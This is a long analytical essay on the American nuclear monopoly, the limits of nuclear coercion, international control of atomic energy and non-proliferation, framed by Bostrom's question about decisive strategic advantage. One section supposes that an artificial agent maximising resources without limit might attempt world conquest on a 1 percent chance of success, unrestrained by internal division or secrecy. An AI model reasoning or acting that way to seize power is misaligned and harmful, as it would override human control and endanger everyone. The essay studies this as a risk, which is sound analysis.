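Moral revulsion affected Truman. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it killed women, children and unarmed people. But revulsion at killing civilians can't explain much about the country as a whole. American firebombing had killed several hundred thousand Japanese, and in August 1945 Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the atomic bombs.

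Most Americans opposed starting a war. In July 1950, with American soldiers losing ground in Korea, only 14 percent told Gallup that the United States should declare war on the Soviet Union at once. But in November 1951 about half were willing to use atomic bombs on military targets in Korea, in a war the United States had not started. Gentile and *NSC 68* both describe the same reluctance to strike first. This reluctance would restrain the owner of a new weapon less if it could provoke its rival into attacking first, which may be why Eisenhower's 1954 paper also ruled out "acts intended to provoke war".

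Democratic politics made the reluctance harder to overcome, but not impossible. A surprise attack would have come before any vote in Congress, and *NSC 68* predicted that the public would rally afterwards. Politics probably mattered more through the budget, because voters wanted their soldiers home in 1945 and the country could not both demobilise and prepare to conquer the Soviet Union. Politics also decided who could argue for war in public, since Matthews, who became ambassador to Ireland, and Anderson both soon lost their posts.

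The burden of ruling a defeated Soviet Union gets too little attention. At the end of 1945 the United States had roughly 400,000 troops in Japan, a country of about 72 million people whose government was cooperating. The same ratio in the Soviet Union, with about 180 million people, would have required a million troops, but the whole American army had only about 550,000 in 1948. In June 1954 Eisenhower told a group of senior officers that victory would leave an area from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without a government or communications, and asked what the civilised world would do about it.

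An owner who wanted only to stop the Soviet bomb project might have avoided occupying the country by bombing the plants again whenever the Soviets rebuilt them. But he would have had to keep finding the plants for decades in a hostile country.

pimpale quotes another of Eisenhower's remarks, that there were not enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets", as his reaction to the expected death toll of a preventive war. Historians usually date it to November 1957, when Eisenhower was answering a panel that wanted the country to build fallout shelters. Many of the bodies he had in mind were American, so the remark is better evidence of the fear of retaliation than of restraint during the monopoly.

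The most debated explanation for American nuclear restraint is a growing taboo. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain this restraint, because the United States also held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. She thinks people gradually came to believe after 1945 that using the bomb was wrong, and that this belief eventually limited what leaders would consider. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), calls the early restraint "self-deterrence" and attributes it to several causes, including scarce bombs, nervous allies, fear of a wider war and moral doubts.

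There is good evidence that something like a taboo existed by 1953. In March of that year, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They wanted more freedom to use the weapons, so they had no reason to invent an obstacle. But the taboo formed too late to explain restraint in 1946. *Containing the Atom* argues that Nitze and other officials deliberately built a tradition of not using the bomb between 1945 and 1950. That is hard to reconcile with *NSC 68*, in which Nitze's group rejected a promise never to use atomic weapons first.

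Later surveys suggest that the taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's theory might imply. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About 19 percent preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Many respondents seem to have avoided the nuclear option because they saw no need for it. However, people answering a survey do not have to give the order, and officials may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do.

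From 1945 to 1948, the shortage of bombs and the Red Army's position in Europe are enough to explain why the United States did not start a war with the Soviet Union. Reluctance to strike first mainly helps explain why it did not build the forces it would have needed for such a war. After about 1950, fear of retaliation and the fact that the United States had no use for a ruined Soviet Union probably did more to prevent an American attack than the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

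### Why Bostrom thinks an artificial agent might not hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why humans might fail to use a decisive advantage, and thinks some might not apply to an artificial agent. The business magazine Dialogue Review summarises three of them: states dislike gambling with what they already have, human organisations are divided, and conquest is expensive.

The point about gambling can be made exact. Suppose an actor that attacks and fails loses everything, while one that does not attack keeps what it has. It should attack if

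P × value of winning > value of what it has now

where P is the chance of success. The answer depends on how much the actor values additional resources. In the table, the first actor simply adds up resources. For the second, value grows with the square root of its resources, so four times as much is only twice as good.

| Holdings after a successful attack | Chance of success needed, first actor | Chance of success needed, second actor |
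|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 91% | 95% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 71% |
| A hundred times as much | 1% | 10% |

Dialogue Review gives the example of a state that will not risk all its territory to gain another 10 percent. The table shows that even an actor indifferent to risk would need a 91 percent chance of success to take that gamble, so the state's refusal has little to do with caution. Cautious actors and those indifferent to risk differ much more when the prize is large. A comfortable government might value ruling the world only slightly more than governing its own country in peace. If it values peace at home 95 percent as much as ruling the world, it needs a 95 percent chance of success, however much territory it could gain. An artificial agent built to increase some quantity without limit, such as the number of computers it controls, might attack with a 1 percent chance of success.

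But a risk-averse actor can also have a strong motive to attack if waiting is risky. If the comfortable government believes it has only an even chance of keeping what it has once a rival catches up, the chance of success it needs before attacking falls from 95 percent to about 48 percent. Russell and von Neumann argued this way because they thought peace was the more dangerous gamble. Aversion to risk therefore restrains a state only while it feels reasonably safe. An artificial agent need not be indifferent to risk either, because its designers might give it goals that it can fully satisfy with modest resources.

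Internal division restrains a conqueror because the members of a coalition know that it may split after defeating its opponents. Dialogue Review describes a movement with 60 percent support that is strong enough to disenfranchise the other 40 percent, but whose own factions could turn on one another. The American record gives this some support, since the officials who wanted war in 1950 could not act without the president and lost their jobs for proposing it. An artificial agent with one set of goals would not face this restraint, but it is less certain that an artificial agent would be united. If it ran as many copies doing different work, they would have to keep the same goals and trust one another, which Bostrom assumes they could.

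The third reason, the harm an attack would cause, depends more on the technology than on who owns it. Bombing twenty Soviet cities would have killed many people. Dialogue Review contrasts this with a bloodless way to disarm every other country, much like the pacifists' machine for switching off weapons. Most of the objections in *NSC 68* would lose their force against such a weapon, even for a human government. Nobody would have to defend western Europe from a disarmed Red Army, and a president could tell himself that he had not started a war.

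Secrecy would remove another restraint. pimpale distinguishes weapons that still work after rivals learn of them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. The owner of a weapon that depends on secrecy can't threaten anyone with it, so he gains from it only by striking. He also has to hide it from the public and most of his own government. In 1950 newspapers, allies and the State Department could object to preventive war because everyone knew the United States had the bomb. A small group with a secret weapon would hear few objections before it acted.

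## Whether nuclear threats make others obey

An owner whose threats always worked would never have to fight, so its reluctance to start a war would hardly limit its power. It could order a rival to withdraw an army or close a laboratory, and the rival would obey. Using a threat to make someone change what they are doing is called compellence. Deterrence only has to keep someone from starting something. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that theorists consider compellence harder than deterrence and that statistical studies support this view. Scholars still disagree about how much nuclear weapons help with compellence.

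### What the target has to believe

Schelling, who coined the word "compellence", attributed part of the difficulty to which side has to move first. A state that wants to deter can draw a line and wait, but one that wants to compel has to act first and set a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep preparing to obey indefinitely. The demand "go back" is also less clear than "stay where you are", because it doesn't specify how far. A government that gives in to an ultimatum does so publicly, whereas one that gives in to deterrence can claim it never meant to attack.

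A target that weighs the costs will obey if

C < (p − s) × H

where C is what obeying would cost it, H is the harm an attack would do, p is the chance of an attack if it refuses, and s is the chance of an attack if it obeys. Suppose H is 1,000 units, p is 5 percent and s is zero. The target will give up anything worth less than 50 units. If it thinks there is still a 4 percent chance of an attack after it obeys, it will give up only things worth less than 10. An unclear demand has the same effect, since a target that doesn't know what would satisfy the threatener can't expect obedience to make it safe.

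The atomic bomb greatly increased H but not p. Few governments will believe a threat to kill a million people over a minor dispute. According to Downes and Glaser, the target will doubt the threat even more if the threatener has little at stake, is exposed to retaliation, or thinks it wrong to use the bomb first. Strong conventional forces can also weaken the threat, because the target will expect the threatener to use those instead. Sechser and Fuhrmann develop a general theory of coercion from such factors in *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They conclude in the book that the conditions for a believable nuclear threat almost never occur together.

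### The monopoly years

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945. At a reception there, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov didn't stop stalling. The conference ended without an agreement.

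Molotov was following Stalin's policy of showing no fear. A year later Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He took the bomb seriously himself, since he had already made building one his government's highest priority. But if he had given in to one threat, the Americans would probably have made further demands, so he had reason to count those demands as part of C. Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak.

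The best-known claim that a nuclear threat worked in these years concerns Iran. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941 and were due to leave by 2 March 1946. The British left, but the Soviets stayed in the north, where they were protecting a separatist government in Iranian Azerbaijan. Iran complained to the United Nations, and the United States supported Iran and protested to Moscow. Later in March the Soviet government announced a withdrawal, which it completed in May.

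In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Soviet troops in Iran in 1946, and his staff corrected him the same day. Senator Henry Jackson later recalled that Truman had threatened to drop the bomb unless the Soviets left within 48 hours. Historians have found no such message in the records. The United States had at most nine bombs during the crisis, and Stalin had other reasons to withdraw. Iran's prime minister had agreed to an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament rejected the following year, after the troops had gone. In May 1946 Stalin wrote to the leader of the separatists that keeping Soviet troops in Iran gave the British and Americans an excuse to keep theirs in places such as Egypt and China. The letter doesn't prove that the bomb had no influence, since Stalin would hardly have admitted to a client that he was afraid, but there is no good evidence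 that anyone threatened him with it.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. In July the United States sent sixty B-29s to Britain as a visible military signal. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers because B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but these were ordinary B-29s that could not carry atomic bombs. The few that could were still in New Mexico, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs. Stalin may have known this, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who dealt with atomic matters, was a Soviet spy.

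The United States sent the B-29s without making a demand. Forrestal, the secretary of defense, recorded three reasons for sending them: to show Americans how serious the situation was, to give the Air Force practice, and to get the British used to having the bombers there. Downes and Glaser classify the American signal as deterrence. It may have deterred the Soviets, since their fighters harassed the aircraft supplying Berlin but did not set out to shoot them down. But the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, still had to spend eleven months flying coal and flour into the city. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, by which time the airlift had made it useless and a Western counter-blockade was hurting eastern Germany.

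### What a sole owner might have demanded

By Downes and Glaser's count, the United States made only one compellent nuclear threat during its monopoly, when Truman warned Japan after Hiroshima that more bombs would follow unless it surrendered. It made none against the Soviet Union, so the monopoly years don't show whether Stalin would have defied an explicit ultimatum. The political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), asks why the United States did so little with its advantage and what it could have done instead.

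A demand to end the Berlin blockade would have been the easiest to enforce. Stalin would have lost little beyond some embarrassment by obeying, he could have done it in a day, and everyone would have seen whether he had. A demand to leave eastern Europe would have been just as clear, but Germany had invaded through that region in 1941 and Stalin considered control of it essential. He could also have sent his army back as soon as the Americans were busy elsewhere.

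Preserving the monopoly would have required a third demand, that the Soviet Union give up its bomb project. This demand mattered most to lasting dominance, but a threat was least likely to achieve it, because every part of the formula made the threat less likely to work. American intelligence had not located the reactor near Kyshtym, so Stalin could have promised to stop and carried on, and the chance of punishment would have depended on the chance of discovery. If he had really stopped, he would have been defenceless against the next ultimatum, which raises s.

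### China in Korea

States without nuclear weapons have often defied states that have them. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) attributes this to the serious political and military drawbacks of using nuclear weapons, which give a weaker state room to fight if it keeps its aims limited. For example, China sent an army into Korea against American troops in October 1950. It had no atomic bombs, though its ally, the Soviet Union, had a few.

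On 30 November Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb was under active consideration. His office quickly qualified the remark. The Chinese kept advancing and took Seoul in January. Downes and Glaser leave this episode off their list because Truman never said what China had to do to avoid an attack.

The Korean War ended in July 1953, and Eisenhower and Dulles later said that nuclear threats had persuaded China to sign the armistice. Downes and Glaser reject the claim because no account of how the two men delivered the threat stands up to scrutiny. Stalin had also died that March, and his successors wanted the war to end. Even if the threat was delivered, it came after China had fought the United States to a stalemate.

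### Four attempts to count

Case histories are open to dispute, so political scientists have tried to settle the question with statistics. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which covers international crises whether or not anyone made a threat. They expected a state to do better when its opponent had more to lose from a longer crisis. They found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and did so in shorter crises. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

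In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used the same dataset but kept only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The state with more warheads achieved its goals in 14 of 26 pairings (54 percent), compared with 4 of 26 (15 percent) for the state with fewer. The advantage remained when he controlled for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes of the crisis, using a probit regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. The ratio in the raw counts is only about 3.5, so the larger figure presumably depends heavily on the statistical model.

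*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion after examining more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in the target's behaviour. Nuclear states made 50 of these threats and succeeded with ten, or 20 percent. Other states succeeded about 32 percent of the time. A statistical analysis that allowed for other differences still found no advantage for nuclear states, or for states with larger arsenals than their targets.

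| Study | Cases | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises, at least one side nuclear | Prevailing in the crisis | An advantage over non-nuclear states |
| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises, both sides nuclear (each pairing counted from both sides) | Achieving basic goals | An advantage for the side with more warheads |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | More than 200 compellent threats, 50 of them by nuclear states | The target complies | No advantage |
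| Downes and Glaser | 10 compellent threats to use nuclear weapons | The target complies, plausibly because of the threat | 3 successes |

### Why the counts disagree

The first three studies measure whether states that own nuclear weapons do well, not the effect of nuclear threats. In most of their cases nobody mentioned the weapons. By Downes and Glaser's definition, only 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's cases, 17 percent of Kroenig's and 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's contain a compellent nuclear threat. Including the other cases is reasonable if the bomb influences every crisis even when nobody mentions it. *Standoffs*, another chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, cites Henry Kissinger's warning that the Soviet arsenal had made overt threats unnecessary. But the crises also include hostage rescues and arms shipments to distant countries, where it is hard to see what the bomb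 could have done.

A state can also win a crisis without compelling anyone, for example by deterring an attack. Kroenig would count that as a victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann would leave it out. Both studies could therefore be correct if nuclear superiority helps a state keep what it has but not take more.

Researchers can count even the same event as a success or a failure. In November 1956, while Britain and France were invading Egypt during the Suez crisis, the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to them alluding to attack by "rocket weapons". They stopped and withdrew. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a success because the targets complied, but Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they think the targets very likely complied for other reasons. The United States was refusing to support the pound, which frightened the British government more than Bulganin's letter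 did.

States also choose which crises to enter. A weak or uncommitted government usually gives way early, so by the time anyone makes a nuclear threat, the remaining opponent is strong or determined. Downes and Glaser argue that this hides the effect of the nuclear balance, because both sides have already taken it into account. They expect the balance to matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, which had not known that the United States had the bomb. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had expected to install his missiles in secret and had not prepared for a nuclear confrontation. He removed them, but the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

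Selection could also hide successes. A government that expects to lose may make a concession before anyone demands it, and no dataset of crises or threats will include that concession. Downes and Glaser answer that large concessions would be easy to see and that they know of none. This answer is weaker for small concessions, such as a minister deciding not to give a speech.

With so few cases, a handful of coding decisions can change the result. Reversing three of the superior side's victories in Kroenig's data would change the score from 14 against 4 to 11 against 7, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Higgins et al. re-analysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold up under reasonable changes to the coding and the model. Sechser and Fuhrmann's ten successes in 50 threats could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent,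 so their data can't show that nuclear states do worse than others. Downes and Glaser's three in ten could reflect a true rate of 11 to 60 percent.

According to the Stimson Center's review of Kroenig's book, conclusions about nuclear superiority depend on only a few key cases, which don't include crises in the Congo or Angola. That seems right, and even the key cases are open to argument. The third success that Downes and Glaser count, for example, came in 1969, when Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear plants, and China returned to talks about the border. The demand was small, and there is no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered attacking. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises work in several different ways, so studies that pool them will disagree.

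### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced more nuclear rhetoric than any conflict since the Cuban missile crisis. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by December 2024. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) thinks that very few of these count as threats. He divides words into allusions to the horror of nuclear war and explicit threats to cause it, and actions into gestures and real preparations. Most of the 135 were allusions, or gestures without any change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces.

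The exception was in late September and early October 2022, when Ukraine was close to severely defeating Russian forces around Kherson. Public and secret evidence then suggested that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of short-range nuclear weapons. Western governments warned Russia against using them. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November, and Russia did not use the weapons. A month after his best-known warning, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had only hinted in reply to Western statements.

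The threats probably had some deterrent effect. NATO countries sent no armies to fight in Ukraine, and they hesitated for months before supplying tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft. Some of this caution would have existed anyway, since Russia's arsenal is dangerous whether or not Putin mentions it. Perkovich does not try to measure how the threats affected their targets, because he thinks this is much harder to judge than the threats themselves.

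The threats achieved little as compellence. Ukraine did not hand over the provinces that Russia claimed to have annexed, and in August 2024 its army, which had no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. Stephen Blank, writing for the Atlantic Council in November 2025, argued that constant threats risked exposing Russia's inability to show its strength in other ways. His article is an opinion piece, but its reasoning fits the theory, because each ignored threat gives the target a reason to lower its estimate of p.

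Russian threats may still work. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in a journal in June 2026, Downes and Glaser consider the danger of nuclear compellence over Ukraine and Taiwan significant. A nuclear threat is most believable when the state making it has something vital at stake and is losing by other means, as Russia was in the autumn of 2022. A state strong enough to dominate the world would seldom be in that position, so it would need some other way to make its threats believable.

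### Making threats work every time

Dominance requires a much better record than three successes in ten. If an owner makes one demand of each of ten governments and the outcomes are independent, each threat must have a 99.5 percent chance of success to give a 95 percent chance that all ten obey. At 30 percent, the chance that all ten obey is about six in a million. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because the other governments would probably take the next threat more seriously if the owner punished the first refusal, but not if it did nothing.

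The owner would therefore need small punishments that are easy to carry out and a reliable way to detect disobedience. Threats can also lead a government to start its own weapons project. Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear bomb, partly because of American nuclear threats, and China tested one in 1964.

The hardest part of making others obey is convincing them that they will be safe if they do. A country threatened by an ordinary rival can keep some of its weapons and resist if the rival breaks its word. Nobody could hold the owner of a dominant technology to its word, and a government that expects endless demands may prefer to refuse the first one while it still has an army. A record of keeping promises would help, but the owner would have to establish it before becoming dominant or persuade its rivals to risk trusting it.

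This problem nearly disappears if the owner can take what it demands by force. The target then loses C whether or not it obeys, so it does better to obey whenever p is greater than s. The United States could not have taken eastern Europe or the Soviet bomb project by force in 1948. If an owner could disarm a rival in an afternoon, the rival would rarely refuse to give up anything the owner could take by force.

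## Keeping others from the bomb: international control and non-proliferation

In 1946 the United States could not take the Soviet bomb project by force, and it had no way to verify a Soviet promise to stop. The first country to have the bomb can still try two weaker methods in that position. It can offer to give up its own bombs under a system that binds everyone, as the American government did that June. Or it can keep them and persuade, pay or coerce other states not to acquire their own, as American governments have tried since.

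### The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. A panel of consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity agency, led the panel, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. The panel completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March.

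The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so an inspector at a national reactor has to guess what the government will do with the plutonium. They proposed giving every dangerous activity to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could run research reactors and the safer kinds of power reactor under licence.

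This rule would have made violations easy to recognise. If only the authority may build a dangerous reactor, anyone else who starts one is breaking the law, whatever the stated purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this "a plain and simple danger signal". The CIA analysts who traced calcium shipments to Elektrostal in 1947 had to work out what the Soviets were building and how far they had got. Under the scheme, a secret plant making uranium metal would have been a violation in itself.

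A government might still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants planned to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized its plants, the others could take over those in their own countries. The American delegate who later presented the plan estimated that a seized plant might yield a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if the government had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing would need several years. If a hidden national project took four years and foreign spies discovered it after 40 months, other countries would have eight months to react. They would have 12 months after a seizure, because everyone would learn of it on the first day. The scheme would have brought many countries closer to a bomb, but it would also have given their rivals more warning.

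*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these proposals, points out a technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would produce power but not explode. Groves and several scientists attacked the idea as soon as the plan became public, and it never worked as hoped. The nearest modern equivalent is low-enriched uranium, which can't be made into a bomb as it is because it contains too little uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. But a country with centrifuges can enrich it further.

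The consultants also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. They wanted the authority to take control of raw materials first and left the timing of the other steps to negotiation. To reassure Americans, they pointed out that the United States would have such plants on its territory throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would therefore be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", as the Soviet government could also conclude.

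### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and let him change it. Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His larger change was to demand punishment for violations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, he listed five offences, among them possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under the UN Charter any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch demanded that they give up that veto for these offences.

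He argued that 12 months was too short for a long debate. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought he had picked the wrong issue. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council voted to, so abolishing the veto would add nothing to their strength. That seems right about military power, but the veto still gave the Soviet Union some legal and political protection, because most council members were friendly to the United States and could otherwise have authorised a war against the Soviet Union.

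Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree never to make or use atomic bombs, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed in return for promises it could not check.

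The American plan had a similar defect for the Soviets. It began with a survey of raw materials. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits at this stage, while the United States gave up almost nothing and could still withdraw. The disclosure also carried a military risk, because American bomber crews badly needed maps of Soviet atomic sites. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two cards to bargain with, their secrecy about their uranium and about their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both immediately.

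Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as "a debate in name only". At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

### Whether either side meant it

Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme sincerely expected it to work. But by the middle of 1946, in their account, the Truman administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with any information it could get about the American project. Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. One has argued that he designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while others think he wanted to limit the damage if the Soviets cheated, and was too vain to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson.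 The United States kept making bombs, and in July it tested two at Bikini Atoll while the commission was meeting.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had made the bomb his highest priority ten months before Baruch spoke, which is better evidence than Gromyko's memory. But it only shows what Stalin wanted while the United States had the bomb and he did not. Nobody offered him real security, so this evidence doesn't settle how he would have responded to such an offer.

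Even sincere negotiators might have failed, because any inspection thorough enough to assure Washington that Moscow was not hiding a bomb project would also have shown American planners what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945.

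If the scheme had worked, the authority would have been something like a singleton for one technology. Only the authority could lawfully have studied atomic explosives, and Baruch wanted it to know more about them than any government so that it could recognise a secret project. But it would have had no army, so stopping a great power would still have required the other great powers to fight.

### The treaty of 1968

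By 1968 five states had tested bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping others from getting them. They drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire it and to accept inspections, and in return they may develop peaceful nuclear energy with help from other members. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

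The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, its owner could remove up to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without the accounts clearly showing a loss. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and chemical samples.

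Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities the year before, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, a large effort by the standards of arms control, but the accounts inspectors check cover only what a government declares. Iraq passed its inspections until the Gulf War of 1991, after which inspectors discovered a secret enrichment project, part of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded with an additional agreement, available since 1997, that gives inspectors access to more places, though states can choose whether to accept it.

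The treaty lets countries enrich uranium themselves, which Lilienthal's consultants had considered too dangerous. As long as inspectors can watch, a member can legally enrich uranium until it is weeks away from having enough material for a bomb, then give notice and withdraw from the treaty. The 1946 scheme would have made a national enrichment plant illegal from the day construction began.

### The nine owners

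| State | First nuclear test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | August 1949 | Recognised |
| Britain | October 1952 | Recognised |
| France | February 1960 | Recognised |
| China | October 1964 | Recognised |
| Israel | No confirmed test; probably had its first bombs by 1967 | Never joined, and has never officially admitted having bombs |
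| India | May 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | May 1998; could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s | Never joined |
| North Korea | October 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

South Africa would be a tenth nuclear-armed state, but it dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent them to Russia by the end of 1996.

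President Kennedy said in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Five states tested the bomb in the first 19 years. Only five more, including South Africa, acquired it in the next 62, and none is known to have done so since 2006.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have sometimes bombed nuclear programmes that they could not stop by treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied attacks on the programmes of states without nuclear weapons from 1941 to 2000. There were seven main campaigns in those years, counting repeated raids by the same attacker as one.

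| Date | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1944 | Britain, Norwegian commandos and the United States | German heavy-water production in occupied Norway |
| September 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak again |
| 1984–1988 | Iraq | Iran's unfinished power reactors at Bushehr |
| January–February 1991 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites |
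| January 1993 | United States | An Iraqi factory linked to enrichment |
| December 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi weapons sites |

Six of the seven attacks were against Iraq or Iran. Fuhrmann and Kreps also included cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back, as India did with Pakistan in the 1980s. They compared pairs of states year by year. A state was more likely to attack, or to consider it, if it had fought the other country before, if the other country was highly autocratic, or if the two governments' foreign policies differed widely.

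Because there have been so few attacks, these results depend heavily on attacks that governments considered but did not carry out, and historians can find those much more easily in American archives than in Soviet or Chinese ones. The main finding, that states bomb the projects of governments they fear, is still plausible. It implies that bombing does little to stop friends and neutrals from getting nuclear weapons. Nobody bombed the French or Indian programme, but a dominant owner would have had to stop both.

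### China, Iraq, North Korea and Syria

To stop a project, a government has to find it in time and be willing to act, and the action has to last.

| Programme | What outsiders had found | Willingness to attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–1964 | The test site, but not how China would fuel its bomb | The United States considered it but would not act alone | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
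| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, which France had supplied and inspectors visited | Israel attacked | The reactor was lost, but Iraq started a larger secret project |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Plutonium production, but not a later enrichment plant | The United States prepared an attack in 1994, then negotiated | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | One secret reactor | The United States declined, and Israel attacked | No known second project |
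| Iran, 2025–2026 | The main plants and the size of the uranium stock | Israel and the United States attacked twice | Damaged plants, and uranium that inspectors cannot locate |

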